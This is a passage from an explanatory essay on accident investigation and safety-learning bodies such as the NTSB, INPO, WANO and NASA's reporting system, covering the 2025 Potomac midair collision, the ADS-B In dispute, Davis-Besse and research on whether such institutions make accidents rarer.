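In January 2024 an Alaska Airlines 737 lost a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Boeing was a party to the NTSB's investigation and had much to lose from it. Two months after the accident, the NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had still not named the employees who worked on its doors. Boeing then supplied the names. In June 2025 the board concluded that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and it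 blamed the company's training, guidance and oversight. Being a party did not protect Boeing from that finding, but missing bolts leave physical evidence. A manufacturer would find it easier to steer an investigation into a fault that only its own engineers understood.

### Causes, courts and blame

The law tells the NTSB to determine the "cause or probable cause" of each accident. The word "probable" lets the board reach a conclusion on incomplete evidence. Its members can still disagree, as they did over TWA Flight 514, when they split three to two. The majority named the crew's decision to descend as the cause and attributed it to unclear air traffic procedures, while the dissenters put more responsibility on the controllers and their procedures. A one-sentence cause can draw attention to the last person who made a mistake. The board's recent findings often list several causes and contributing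 factors.

Federal law bars the use of any part of a board report in a suit for damages. Without this rule, the parties would have an even stronger motive to treat the investigation as preparation for a trial. The rule covers the board's analysis and its conclusion about the cause, but lawyers can use the factual reports that investigators write during the investigation. Investigators can also testify about what they found, though not about what they think it means. A company therefore still has reason to care what goes into the factual record.

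Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation, applies a similar principle across most of the world. Under Annex 13, the only objective of an investigation is prevention: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft can send representatives. The NTSB works on more than 450 new foreign cases a year in that role, so American investigators can learn of a fault in an American-built aircraft wherever it first appears. Wood (2026) notes in *NTSB Final Report* that Annex 13 also recommends a final report within twelve months where possible.

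The rule stops safety investigators from deciding what anyone deserves, but it does not protect anyone from prosecution. French prosecutors, for example, took Continental Airlines to trial over the Concorde crash of 2000 after a metal strip from a Continental aircraft had burst the Concorde's tyre. A board may also name those responsible for a failure, as the finding against Boeing shows.

### Recorders and public evidence

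Flight recorders make investigators less dependent on witnesses. One recorder stores measurements such as altitude and speed, and another stores the sounds in the cockpit. Pilots were wary of being recorded at work, and US law forbids the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio, although it can publish a written transcript. Operators must preserve wreckage and records until the NTSB takes custody. In 2025 the NTSB read data from 529 recorders and other electronic devices.

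Evidence can still disappear. The cockpit recorder on the Alaska Airlines jet kept only the most recent two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off after the emergency landing, so it recorded over the whole event.

The NTSB puts the evidence for each case in a public docket. For major accidents it can question witnesses at a public hearing, and the board members debate and vote on the final report in public. This openness partly makes up for the weakness of the party system, because a rival manufacturer, an academic or a bereaved relative can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. INPO's reports get no such scrutiny, but its concern that people would be less frank in public is one reason why NTSB investigations do not replace confidential reporting.

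### Recommendations and replies

When the Department of Transportation receives a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), it must reply in writing within 90 days. The NTSB then grades the reply and keeps the recommendation open until the recipient acts or the board gives up. Journalists and members of Congress can quickly see which recipients have refused which recommendations from labels such as "Open, Acceptable Response" and "Closed, Unacceptable Action".

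In 2025 the board closed 113 recommendations because the recipients had done what it asked or something as good, and closed 12 because the responses were unacceptable. Aviation did worse than the total, with 17 acceptable responses and 8 unacceptable ones, though the numbers are small and many of the recommendations were several years old. The board also counted 356 safety improvements that its work had brought about without a formal recommendation, 320 of them in aviation. Companies often prefer to fix a problem before the board publishes anything about it.

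### The collision over the Potomac

At 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington and fell into the Potomac River. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave senators the NTSB's analysis of the collision.

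The jet was approaching one runway when the controller asked its crew to circle to runway 33 instead. The new path crossed Route 4, a published helicopter route along the river with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The two aircraft collided at 278 feet. Even a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a landing jet, and closer if it drifted towards the middle of the river.

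The cockpit recorder changed the investigators' view of the helicopter crew by showing that they had not heard two of the controller's messages in full. The controller told them that the jet was circling to runway 33, but poor reception kept them from hearing the word "circling". When the controller later told them to pass behind the jet, someone aboard the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction. From the controller's side alone, the crew would have seemed to ignore a clear instruction.

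The helicopter's instructor twice said he could see the jet and asked for visual separation, under which pilots take responsibility for watching another aircraft and avoiding it. Five airliners were approaching from the south in the dark. Another Army instructor told investigators he sometimes answered calls about distant aircraft before he had found them, and the board thought it likely that the helicopter's instructor had the same habit. The jet's crew noticed the helicopter about one second before the collision, and the helicopter's crew never realised they were about to collide.

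On 11 March, six weeks after the accident, the NTSB published two urgent recommendations. It asked the FAA to close a stretch of Route 4 whenever aircraft were using the runway that crossed it, and to provide another route for helicopters. Three days later the FAA removed that stretch from its charts altogether. It also stopped aircraft from using the affected runways during certain essential helicopter flights. The NTSB rated the FAA's response to the first recommendation as exceeding its request, and left the second open while the FAA worked on a new route.

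The FAA had already restricted helicopters near the airport on its own in January and temporarily ended visual separation between helicopters and aeroplanes there in February, according to its *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*. The urgent recommendations therefore helped make emergency restrictions permanent, but the agency would probably have kept some of them anyway.

The rest of the investigation looked at why the route had stayed open for so long. FAA data showed that between January 2018 and February 2025, aeroplanes and helicopters on two routes near the airport had come within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. Some encounters were probably ordinary flights by pilots who could see each other, but the encounters clustered in a few places, including the collision site. An FAA order required officials to review helicopter charts every year, but the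 agency could not produce a record of any review for Washington. A contractor who had inspected the tower's work had also warned the tower's manager about conflicts with the helicopter routes.

The NTSB held the investigation's final board meeting on 27 January 2026, two days before the first anniversary of the midair collision over the Potomac River. The board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

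The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first in its statement of probable cause. The agency had put a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, had failed to review its routes and data, and had not acted on earlier recommendations. The board also named the system's heavy reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, and the workload of a controller handling helicopters and airliners at once. It faulted the Army for not making its pilots aware of altimeter errors, which had led this crew to fly too high. Congress had separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, so that the board could reach conclusions like these.

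Some findings ruled out popular explanations. The tower had fewer controllers than its target, for instance, but enough people were on duty that night for one of them to handle the helicopters separately. Other findings were weaker than they should have been because the FAA had lost evidence. The agency took almost three and a half hours to decide to test the controllers for drugs, and by then they had left. It tested them about 18 to 20 hours after the accident and never tested them for alcohol. The board found no sign of impairment but said that the missing tests limited its evidence.

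In December 2025, before the board's final meeting, the government admitted in a lawsuit by a victim's family that it had breached its duty of care.

### Eleven unacceptable answers

The longest argument has been over a cockpit receiver called ADS-B In. Aircraft in busy US airspace must broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out. ADS-B In picks up those broadcasts, so a crew can see nearby aircraft on a display and hear a warning. The FAA has required ADS-B Out since 2020 but has never required ADS-B In, which the NTSB has recommended since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026).

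The jet's older warning system alerted its crew to traffic about 20 seconds before the collision. It could not tell them to climb or break off their descent, because its designers had disabled such commands near the ground to prevent false alarms. In a simulation the NTSB (2026) described, ADS-B In would have warned the crew 59 seconds before the collision and given the helicopter's direction and distance. Homendy told senators that the accident would not have happened with ADS-B In aboard. The simulation cannot show how the pilots would have responded, although a minute is a long time for pilots to avoid an aircraft whose position they know.

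The objections were mainly about cost. Sam Graves, who chairs the House transport committee, argued that a requirement would burden private flyers. Homendy replied that a portable receiver can cost as little as $400, and that airlines can equip an airliner for about $50,000, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The NTSB can make a recommendation without weighing these costs against the benefits, while a regulator normally has to justify the expense of a new rule. That difference explains some of the FAA's reluctance, but it hardly explains why the reluctance lasted eighteen years.

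Since the board could not order the change, it tried to persuade Congress. In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which required ADS-B In. The House voted on the bill under a fast-track procedure that needed a two-thirds majority, and it fell one vote short. House leaders introduced their own bill, the ALERT Act, which they said was meant to address all 50 recommendations.

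The board disagreed that the bill would do so. Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) wrote to the committees in February that they could not support it, partly because it did not fully require ADS-B In. The board published a comparison of the bill with its recommendations, and its staff advised the committees on a new draft. In March, NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) said that the revised text would address the recommendations once the agencies had carried it out. The House passed the bill in April by 396 votes to 10. The board cannot vote on or veto legislation, but the bill's sponsors had come to need its support.

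The two chambers then spent months trying to reconcile their bills. In September the NTSB announced that 11 of the FAA's 33 answers were unacceptable, including its answer on ADS-B In. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) explains that the label can mean that an agency disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or acts too slowly. The FAA had already finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing them in six others, and had issued a directive to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, had said in July that the agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

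Congressional leaders announced a final compromise, called the ROTOR Act, on 7 December 2026. It sets a 2031 deadline for ADS-B In (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). It also orders reviews of helicopter routes and requires an expert panel on the FAA's safety management (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). Neither chamber had voted on it when it was announced. Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that leaders expected to attach it to a large year-end package, probably a government funding bill due for a vote that week.

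The compromise also narrows an exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position. The Black Hawk was not broadcasting on the night of the collision. The NTSB found that this made no difference, although many people thought it was a cause. The tower could see the helicopter on radar, and the jet had no equipment to receive the signal. The exemption will matter more once airliners carry receivers, because these can warn a crew only about aircraft that are broadcasting.

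The FAA acted within three days when the board asked it to close a few miles of helicopter route. If the compromise becomes law, the deadline for installing ADS-B In receivers will fall 23 years after the board first asked for them. The evidence for the receivers was strong long before 2025, but thousands of aircraft owners would have had to pay for them, and the board could not force the FAA to require them.

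### Reporting to NASA

The Washington investigation also found that the Army had taken little part in safety reporting systems and that its safety staff did not know helicopters regularly flew above the permitted height. The NTSB recommended that the Army survey its helicopter pilots to find out what discouraged them from filing reports. Civil aviation had faced the same question half a century earlier, after TWA Flight 514.

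That flight, a Boeing 727 with 92 people aboard, had diverted to Dulles because of high winds at Washington's other airport. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was more than 40 miles away. The pilots thought this meant they could immediately descend to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the runway. The United crew had made the same mistake in October. Controllers assumed that pilots would stay high until they had passed the mountains.

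Such a crew can report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and every airline can learn from the report. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it, partly because pilots distrusted the FAA and partly because NASA researchers wanted the data to study human error. Once NASA's analysts have finished with a report, they return the strip that identifies the reporter and keep no copy, so NASA has no name to give the FAA or a court. They also remove names from the report and make dates and other details less specific if they might reveal who was involved.

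Reporters also get limited immunity. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs through an altitude assigned to another aircraft. If the FAA learns of this from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules, and the violation stays on the pilot's record. But it will not fine or suspend a pilot who can show that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. The date-stamped strip that NASA returns serves as proof.

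The FAA attaches conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have gone five years without another violation. A separate rule bars the FAA from using the reports themselves as evidence for a penalty, except in cases of crimes and accidents. The arrangement rewards people for admitting honest mistakes but does not protect a pilot who knowingly flies drunk or causes a crash.

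At least two analysts read each report within a few working days and decide whether it describes an urgent hazard. Many of the analysts are retired pilots and controllers. If they find an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. For less urgent problems, NASA can send a notice or raise the matter in its regular calls with the FAA. Edited reports also go into a public database, and NASA prints a selection in a monthly newsletter called *Callback*, so pilots can read about each other's mistakes. The published reports leave out the names and airlines of the people involved.

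The system's reports are much better at showing how a mistake happens than how often it happens. People choose whether to report, and those who fear a penalty have the most reason to do so. A rise in reports of altitude errors might mean that pilots are making more of them or that the FAA has become better at catching them. NASA warns users not to treat the numbers as accident rates.

Airlines and the government have since built other channels on the same principle, including programmes in which airlines share flight data. According to AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026), Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, told a safety meeting in November 2026 that these efforts grew out of a run of accidents in the 1990s. He said they needed legal protection so that organisations would not fear enforcement action. He credited information sharing with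 helping to reduce fatal accidents in private and business flying, but said the improvement was levelling off.

Automatic data can also catch what nobody thinks to report. Helicopter crews near Washington had little reason to report flying beneath airliners on a published route, because the practice was normal and they believed the route kept them clear. After the collision, the NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such encounters and their locations. It also asked the FAA to notify the people involved promptly, while recordings still exist and the crews can remember what they saw.

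## Do these institutions make accidents rarer?

US reactors shut down unexpectedly far less often than they did when the utilities founded INPO, and US airliners crash far less often than they did when the NTSB opened. It is much harder to tell how much of the improvement these bodies caused. Over the same decades, engineers built more reliable equipment, companies trained their crews better, regulators tightened their rules, and many reactors passed to owners with a stronger financial reason to keep them running. Researchers also lack a US comparison group, because every US utility with a reactor joined INPO and the NTSB covers every US airline. Homendy acknowledges in the NTSB's report to Congress for 2025 that "it can be difficult to quantify our agency's full impact", because the board measures its success in accidents that do not happen.

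The worst accidents are also too rare for anyone to measure a change in how often they happen. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, uses the NRC's computer models to estimate the risk of serious damage to a reactor's core. For one common type of plant, the risk was about 1 in 10,000 a year with the equipment failures typical of the early 1990s, and about 1 in 69,000 with recent performance. If 100 reactors ran for 40 years, the chance of no such accident would be about 67 percent at the higher risk and 94 percent at the lower. The absence of a US meltdown since 1979 is therefore weak evidence that reactors have become safer, let alone that INPO made them so.

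Researchers mostly count smaller events instead of accidents, but those counts depend on what people report. Bizet (2017) studied the significant safety events that French nuclear stations declared, and found that local monitoring made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but did not make them take more care over safety. Someone looking only at the number of reports could have concluded that the closely monitored plants were more dangerous.

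### US reactors since 1980

Emergency shutdowns are harder to hide because the plant stops producing electricity. The table gives the Nuclear Energy Institute's figures for shutdowns and for capability factor, which is roughly the share of a plant's maximum output that it can deliver.

| Year | Automatic shutdowns at the median reactor | Unplanned shutdowns nationwide | Capability factor |
|---|---|---|---|
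| 1980 | 7.3 | – | 62.7% |
| 1988 | – | 285 | – |
| 2000 | 0 | 92 | 91.1% |
| 2018 | 0 | 44 | 93.4% |

Other safety measures also improved. In 1997 the NRC's chair, Shirley Jackson, said that the agency's safety indicators, which included a count of significant events, had improved for twelve years. INPO reported no significant operational events in 2018, and put workers' collective radiation dose at a seventh of its level in the 1980s. Weaker plants improved too, as one would expect if INPO gives its weakest members the most attention. By the late 2010s, a plant at the 25th percentile of INPO's combined index scored better than the median plant had in 2006.

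The Nuclear Energy Institute, a lobby group, has an interest in making the industry look safe, and INPO helped with its report, but figures on shutdowns and electricity output are hard to fake. The institute credits INPO, but also the utilities, the NRC and a shift towards rules that focus on the equipment most likely to cause an accident. Outsiders have been less impressed. David Lochbaum, an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, examined 14 near misses at US plants in 2010 alone, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*.

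The timing of the improvements helps a little in separating their causes. In INPO's first decade, the average US reactor's output rose only from about 60 to 66 percent of its maximum, and most of the gain came in the 1990s. If INPO caused the later improvement, its methods took a long time to work, which is plausible because it had to train staff and win over reluctant executives. Unplanned shutdowns halved between 1988 and 1996, before the main wave of reactor sales, so new owners cannot explain that part of the fall.

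Regulation is a more serious rival explanation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC hired 146 inspectors, trained them more strictly and imposed larger fines. The Nation, a left-wing magazine, reports that a Republican Congress then pressed the agency to ease off in the 1990s, and that its fines and citations had dropped markedly by the end of the decade. Unplanned shutdowns kept falling, from 157 in 1995 to 80 in 1998. This suggests that something besides fear of the NRC was reducing them, and INPO is an obvious candidate. But plants also kept the equipment and training that the stricter rules had made them buy, and fines could also have dropped because better-run plants committed fewer violations.

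In *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Khan (1998) built a computer model of how information moves between INPO and the industry and connected it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. According to Camacho's summary, INPO's work in the simulation led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even when its purpose was safety rather than efficiency. This is plausible, because a utility that hears about a failed pump elsewhere can replace its own before it breaks. But the size of the benefit in the model depends on assumptions about how utilities respond to advice, so the thesis explains how INPO could improve a plant but is much weaker evidence of how much it did.

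Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) had a real comparison group, though it studied ownership rather than INPO. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities with state-regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety. Hausman measured the change in safety at the sold reactors and subtracted the change at the unsold ones. This method, difference-in-differences, removes any improvement both groups shared, such as the effect of a new NRC rule. She found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors generated more electricity.

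Under the old system, utilities had little reason to worry about lost output because a regulated monopoly earns its profit on the money it has invested, not on how efficiently it runs (Benson 2019, *Unbundling the Atom*). A company that sells power in a competitive market loses income whenever a safety problem stops its reactor. But the gain in safety may have been small. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research. Using emergency shutdowns as their measure, they found much smaller and less statistically significant effects. Hausman is also more cautious in her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, than in her paper. She writes in the summary that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

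Both groups of reactors belonged to INPO, so its effect largely cancels out of Hausman's comparison. Her study is still evidence that financial incentives alone may improve the indicators that INPO's supporters cite.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a near miss in 1977 whose lessons might have prevented Three Mile Island. It had a worse one in 2002. On 5 March, maintenance workers found a football-sized hole in the steel head that closes the top of the reactor vessel, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubing and corroded the steel.

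Workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered by chance a hole in the reactor vessel head, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. The hole went through 6.63 inches of steel to a thin stainless steel lining, which was holding back the full pressure of the cooling system, though it was not designed to. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, calls it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

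According to the trade journal NEI Magazine, NRC inspectors concluded that evidence of the corrosion existed by 1998 at the latest and that the company had missed several chances to find it. Boric acid and rust had clogged the filters of radiation monitors, and acid deposits had built up on the fins of air coolers and on the reactor head, where staff had not properly removed them. The NRC itself had let the company postpone a shutdown for inspection.

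An NRC task force concluded that the company could have prevented the damage. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the first reason it gave was that the NRC, the plant and the nuclear industry had all failed to review relevant operating experience and follow it up. The utilities had created INPO to do that work. INPO evaluated US plants regularly during those years, so its teams almost certainly visited Davis-Besse while the signs were accumulating. INPO keeps its grades and reports secret, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether an evaluator noticed the deposits or lowered the plant's grade because of them.

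In November 2002, INPO sent its members a report on the corrosion with recommendations they had to act on. Two years later it published principles for a strong safety culture, which it wanted managers to apply well beyond corrosion. The NRC's task force made 51 recommendations to the agency itself, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC. Several of the recommendations concerned how the agency assesses operating experience and uses it in training. The owner agreed to keep the plant shut until it had replaced the head and changed the plant's safety culture.

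Davis-Besse weakens the argument based on shutdowns and output. The Nuclear Energy Institute argues that a well-run plant is a safe plant. This is usually true when a pump or transformer fails, because the same failure that endangers the reactor also stops it. But the corrosion at Davis-Besse caused no trouble while the reactor was running. In 2002, the year workers found the hole, US reactors had 73 unplanned shutdowns, the fewest in any year since at least 1988. Financial incentives can also work against safety in such a case, because an owner who loses money whenever the reactor stops has a reason to put off inspections as well as to prevent breakdowns.

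### WANO and Fukushima

WANO, the international body that operators founded after Chernobyl, reviews plants with teams from other companies, much as INPO does. WANO could not fine a company, close a reactor or publish its criticism. INPO cannot close a reactor either, but a national regulator and insurers back it up. WANO's members answered to dozens of governments, some of which supervised reactors much less strictly.

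In 2019 INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, told senators that by WANO's measures the US nuclear industry performed better than any other country's. This is only weak evidence that INPO's stricter version of peer review works better, because countries also differ in their regulators, their electricity markets and the age of their reactors.

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of less than 6 metres. The water knocked out the emergency power supply, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not built defences against one. A Japanese parliamentary commission called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the company, its regulator and the government. Before the accident,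 Japanese reactors had one of the world's lowest rates of unplanned shutdowns, which is another reason not to treat that rate as a guide to the worst risks.

WANO's lack of sanctions only partly explains its failure. Its reviewers looked mainly at how people operated and maintained a plant, rather than at whether its designers had assumed a large enough wave. Sanctions would have made no difference unless reviewers raised that question. If they had, sanctions might have helped, because TEPCO already had its own warning and a strong financial reason to delay. Later in 2011, WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews that would also cover emergency preparedness, severe accidents and some aspects of plant design. They still did not give WANO the power to shut down a plant if its operator ignored the findings.

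### Airline accidents and adopted advice

Airline accident rates were falling long before the NTSB opened in 1967. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reproduces figures for American Airlines, which had 24.8 accidents per million departures in the late 1950s, 14.2 in the early 1960s, 7.7 in the late 1960s and 3.8 in the early 1980s. About half of that fall came before the NTSB existed, while airlines were replacing propeller aircraft with jets, so the NTSB's independence cannot have been the main cause. Investigation may still have contributed to the early improvement, because the federal government was already investigating crashes.

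Only a small minority of accidents are fatal. By the late 1990s, fatal ones happened about once in every three million flights. In February 2009 a commuter airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, and killed 50 people. After that, no accident on a US airliner killed more than one passenger until the collision over the Potomac in January 2025.

The most quoted claim about this improvement concerns the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies that began work in the late 1990s. It aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80 percent in ten years, and the FAA later announced a fall of 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. That figure compares the risk at the start and end of the decade, so it includes the effects of everything that changed in between. The FAA gave part of the credit to new aircraft and new regulations.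 A few crashes can also strongly affect such a comparison. Two crashes killed 340 people on US airlines in 1996, while nobody died in a US airline accident in 2002.

The team's method for choosing safety measures was more careful than the one behind its headline figure. Its analysts reviewed past accidents and estimated how likely each proposed change, such as a better terrain warning, would have been to prevent them, then adjusted the result for how much of the fleet had adopted the change. This is a sensible way to decide which measures to pay for first. But the scores are experts' judgements about whether accidents would have been prevented, and nobody can check them against a fleet that did not adopt the changes.

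The adoption of the NTSB's recommendations is easier to measure, though the usual figure of 82 percent overstates it by leaving out recommendations that are still open. About two-thirds of all the recommendations the board had issued by August 2024 had been adopted. Some of the open ones are recent and will succeed, while others have stalled. At the end of 2025, the NTSB listed 197 open recommendations to which it considered the response of a federal transport agency or the Coast Guard unacceptable. Of these, 62 were addressed to the road safety agency and 60 to the FAA. The board successfully closed 113 recommendations that year, well below its average of 188 a year for 2021 to 2025.

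The board itself also decides whether a response is good enough, and it counts small and large changes equally. After a fire on a passenger vessel in Boston, one of its recommendations went to a trade association, which responded by telling its members about the accident. After another ferry fire, a ship-classification society began to rewrite its rules for fuel pipes. Each counts as one recommendation, although new piping rules probably prevent more fires than a notice does.

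In much of the world, investigators often never publish advice that anyone could adopt. Agencies publish final reports on only about half of the accidents they investigate under international rules, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). Mark Searle, safety director of the airlines' trade association IATA, said in November 2026 that the share showed no sign of progress. China had still not published a final report on the China Eastern crash of 2022. It was unclear when India would publish one on the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, although the usual deadline is a year.

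Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, said that agencies usually blame a shortage of expert staff. Some cases are also politically sensitive because investigators suspect that someone brought the aircraft down on purpose. Searle complained that "the industry can't learn" without solid recommendations. This is somewhat too strong, because manufacturers and foreign investigators often take part in an investigation and can act on what they find before it is published. An airline in a third country doesn't have that access. If there were good data on which countries publish, researchers could check whether those countries' airlines later have fewer accidents, but countries that publish also tend to be richer and have stronger regulators.

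### Learning and forgetting

Several researchers have tried to measure learning directly by checking whether a company has fewer accidents after it has had one. Haunschild and Sullivan followed US airlines from 1983 to 1997 and sorted the causes of their accidents and incidents into 23 types. They suspected that airlines would learn more from events with many different causes, because a single obvious cause makes it easy to blame the pilot and stop investigating.

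As an example, an executive described how one of his airline's pilots took off without de-icing and, within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on two engines. The events looked unrelated until the airline examined them together and realised that its pressure to depart on time had contributed to both.

In the data, airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer of them, and in particular fewer pilot errors. An increase of about two points on the researchers' scale of variety was associated with 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, a large difference given that the more specialised airlines averaged 7.42. Repeated experience of the same cause helped only with accidents that had a single cause. These findings give some support to the NTSB's practice of listing several causes and contributing factors.

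The effect did not appear at the largest carriers. Their accident rates fell as the whole industry accumulated experience, which Haunschild and Sullivan attribute to better technology, changes in regulation and learning across the industry. Any effect the NTSB had on these airlines, which carry most passengers, would be mixed in with those causes, and the study's method cannot separate it out.

Much of this research also relies on a method that, according to *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, finds learning even where there is none. Researchers typically use the numbers of past successes and past failures to predict whether the next attempt will fail. Even if failures are completely random, each one ends a run of successes. Among attempts with the same number of past failures, the one that fails therefore always has the most past successes, so the method wrongly estimates that success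 makes later failure more likely. It offsets this error by estimating that past failures make later failure less likely, which looks like learning.

The paper tested this on random data with a failure rate of 1 percent. The method produced a "significant" result about half the time, instead of the expected one time in twenty. A better method found no direct evidence in liver transplant records that surgeons learned from failure. The paper lists Haunschild and Sullivan's study among those with a similar design, but the criticism applies most clearly to claims about the number of past accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan's main finding is about the variety of causes, which the random data did not cover, so the criticism weakens that finding but does not refute it.

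*No Firm Is an Island* comes closer to testing institutions. It covers large airlines around the world from 1981 to 2011 and examines whether they learn faster from failures when industry oversight bodies monitor them more strongly and actively. It found that monitoring influenced the rate of learning and that such outside forces were a major driver of improvement. Because oversight differs between countries, the study has some of the variation that single-country studies lack. But it covers monitoring in general, and a country with a strong investigation board usually has a strong regulator too, so their effects are hard to separate.

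Coal mines provide better data, because there are thousands of them and they have had many fatal accidents. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) used federal records of 20,864 US mines from 1983 to 2006, with 938 fatal accidents. After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine fell by about 85 percent for two years, according to a summary by Madsen's university, BYU. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by only 7 percent for a year.

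A fatal accident also made fatal accidents at other US mines about 2.5 to 3 percent less likely. This smaller reduction matters more than the 85 percent one. The records contain about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5 to 3 percent reduction lasting one year would prevent about one. The mine that had the accident would normally have another only once in about 250 years, so even an 85 percent reduction there for two years prevents less than a hundredth of an accident. If Madsen's estimates are right, nearly all the benefit of a lesson comes from spreading it to other mines. However, small effects are the easiest to get wrong, and tighter regulation after a disaster may account for some of this one.

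Madsen could not establish why mines lost the lessons of past accidents. He pointed out that 37 percent of the industry's workers leave each year and take their memories with them. He also recommended less punitive investigations, a reasonable idea that his data did not test. A permanent federal agency inspected mines and investigated their accidents throughout the period, but this was not enough to preserve the lessons at each mine.

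Lessons can fade because priorities shift, as well as because staff leave. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue that a serious error pushes an organisation towards safety and away from other goals, such as efficiency and innovation. As the memory weakens, managers return to those goals, which leads to the next serious error. Their opening example is NASA, which lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. They tested the theory on pharmaceutical companies that introduced new drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004, and the results supported it.

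This is probably the best argument for a permanent outside body, which has no product to launch. INPO's evaluators keep coming back to a plant after its managers have turned to other things. The argument is mostly theoretical, since none of these studies compares how quickly companies forget with and without such a body. Davis-Besse also shows that evaluators can miss problems the managers have stopped noticing.

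### How strong is the evidence?

The best-supported claim is that investigation boards find out why accidents happen. Outsiders can check the boards' reasoning against physical evidence, such as the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines jet or the recording of a blocked radio call over the Potomac. The claim is less well supported for bodies that work in secret, and it does not cover dangers that have not yet caused an accident. At Davis-Besse, the full explanation came only after a repair crew had found the hole by chance.

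There is fairly good evidence that companies and agencies adopt the lessons, but it comes largely from the institutions themselves. The NTSB grades the responses to its own recommendations, and INPO checks in private whether members have acted on its warnings. The most expensive lessons are also adopted least reliably, as with the long refusal to require ADS-B In.

The claim that these institutions make accidents rarer has the weakest support. INPO probably contributed to the fall in emergency shutdowns, because its work closely matches the problem and the improvement lasted a long time, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the NRC and the market. Meltdowns are too rare to show whether it has reduced them. The most convincing cases are those in which a single remedy addresses a single kind of accident. After TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in 1974, the FAA ordered airlines to install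 devices that warn pilots when they are flying too close to the ground, and US airliners then flew into terrain much less often. Even there, much of the improvement came from the device and the FAA's order, and the NTSB contributed by explaining why they were needed.

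## Why have some US safety boards been fragile?

A permanent body can keep reminding an industry of old lessons only while it has money, staff and members. The US Chemical Safety Board has been fragile despite its legal protections. Congress created it by statute, gave its members fixed five-year terms and barred other agencies from directing its work, much as it had done for the NTSB. But the board opened more than seven years late, and President Trump has proposed closing it in six budgets. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no statute of its own, and an acting cabinet secretary removed all its members by memo less than three years after it started work.

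### Seven years without money

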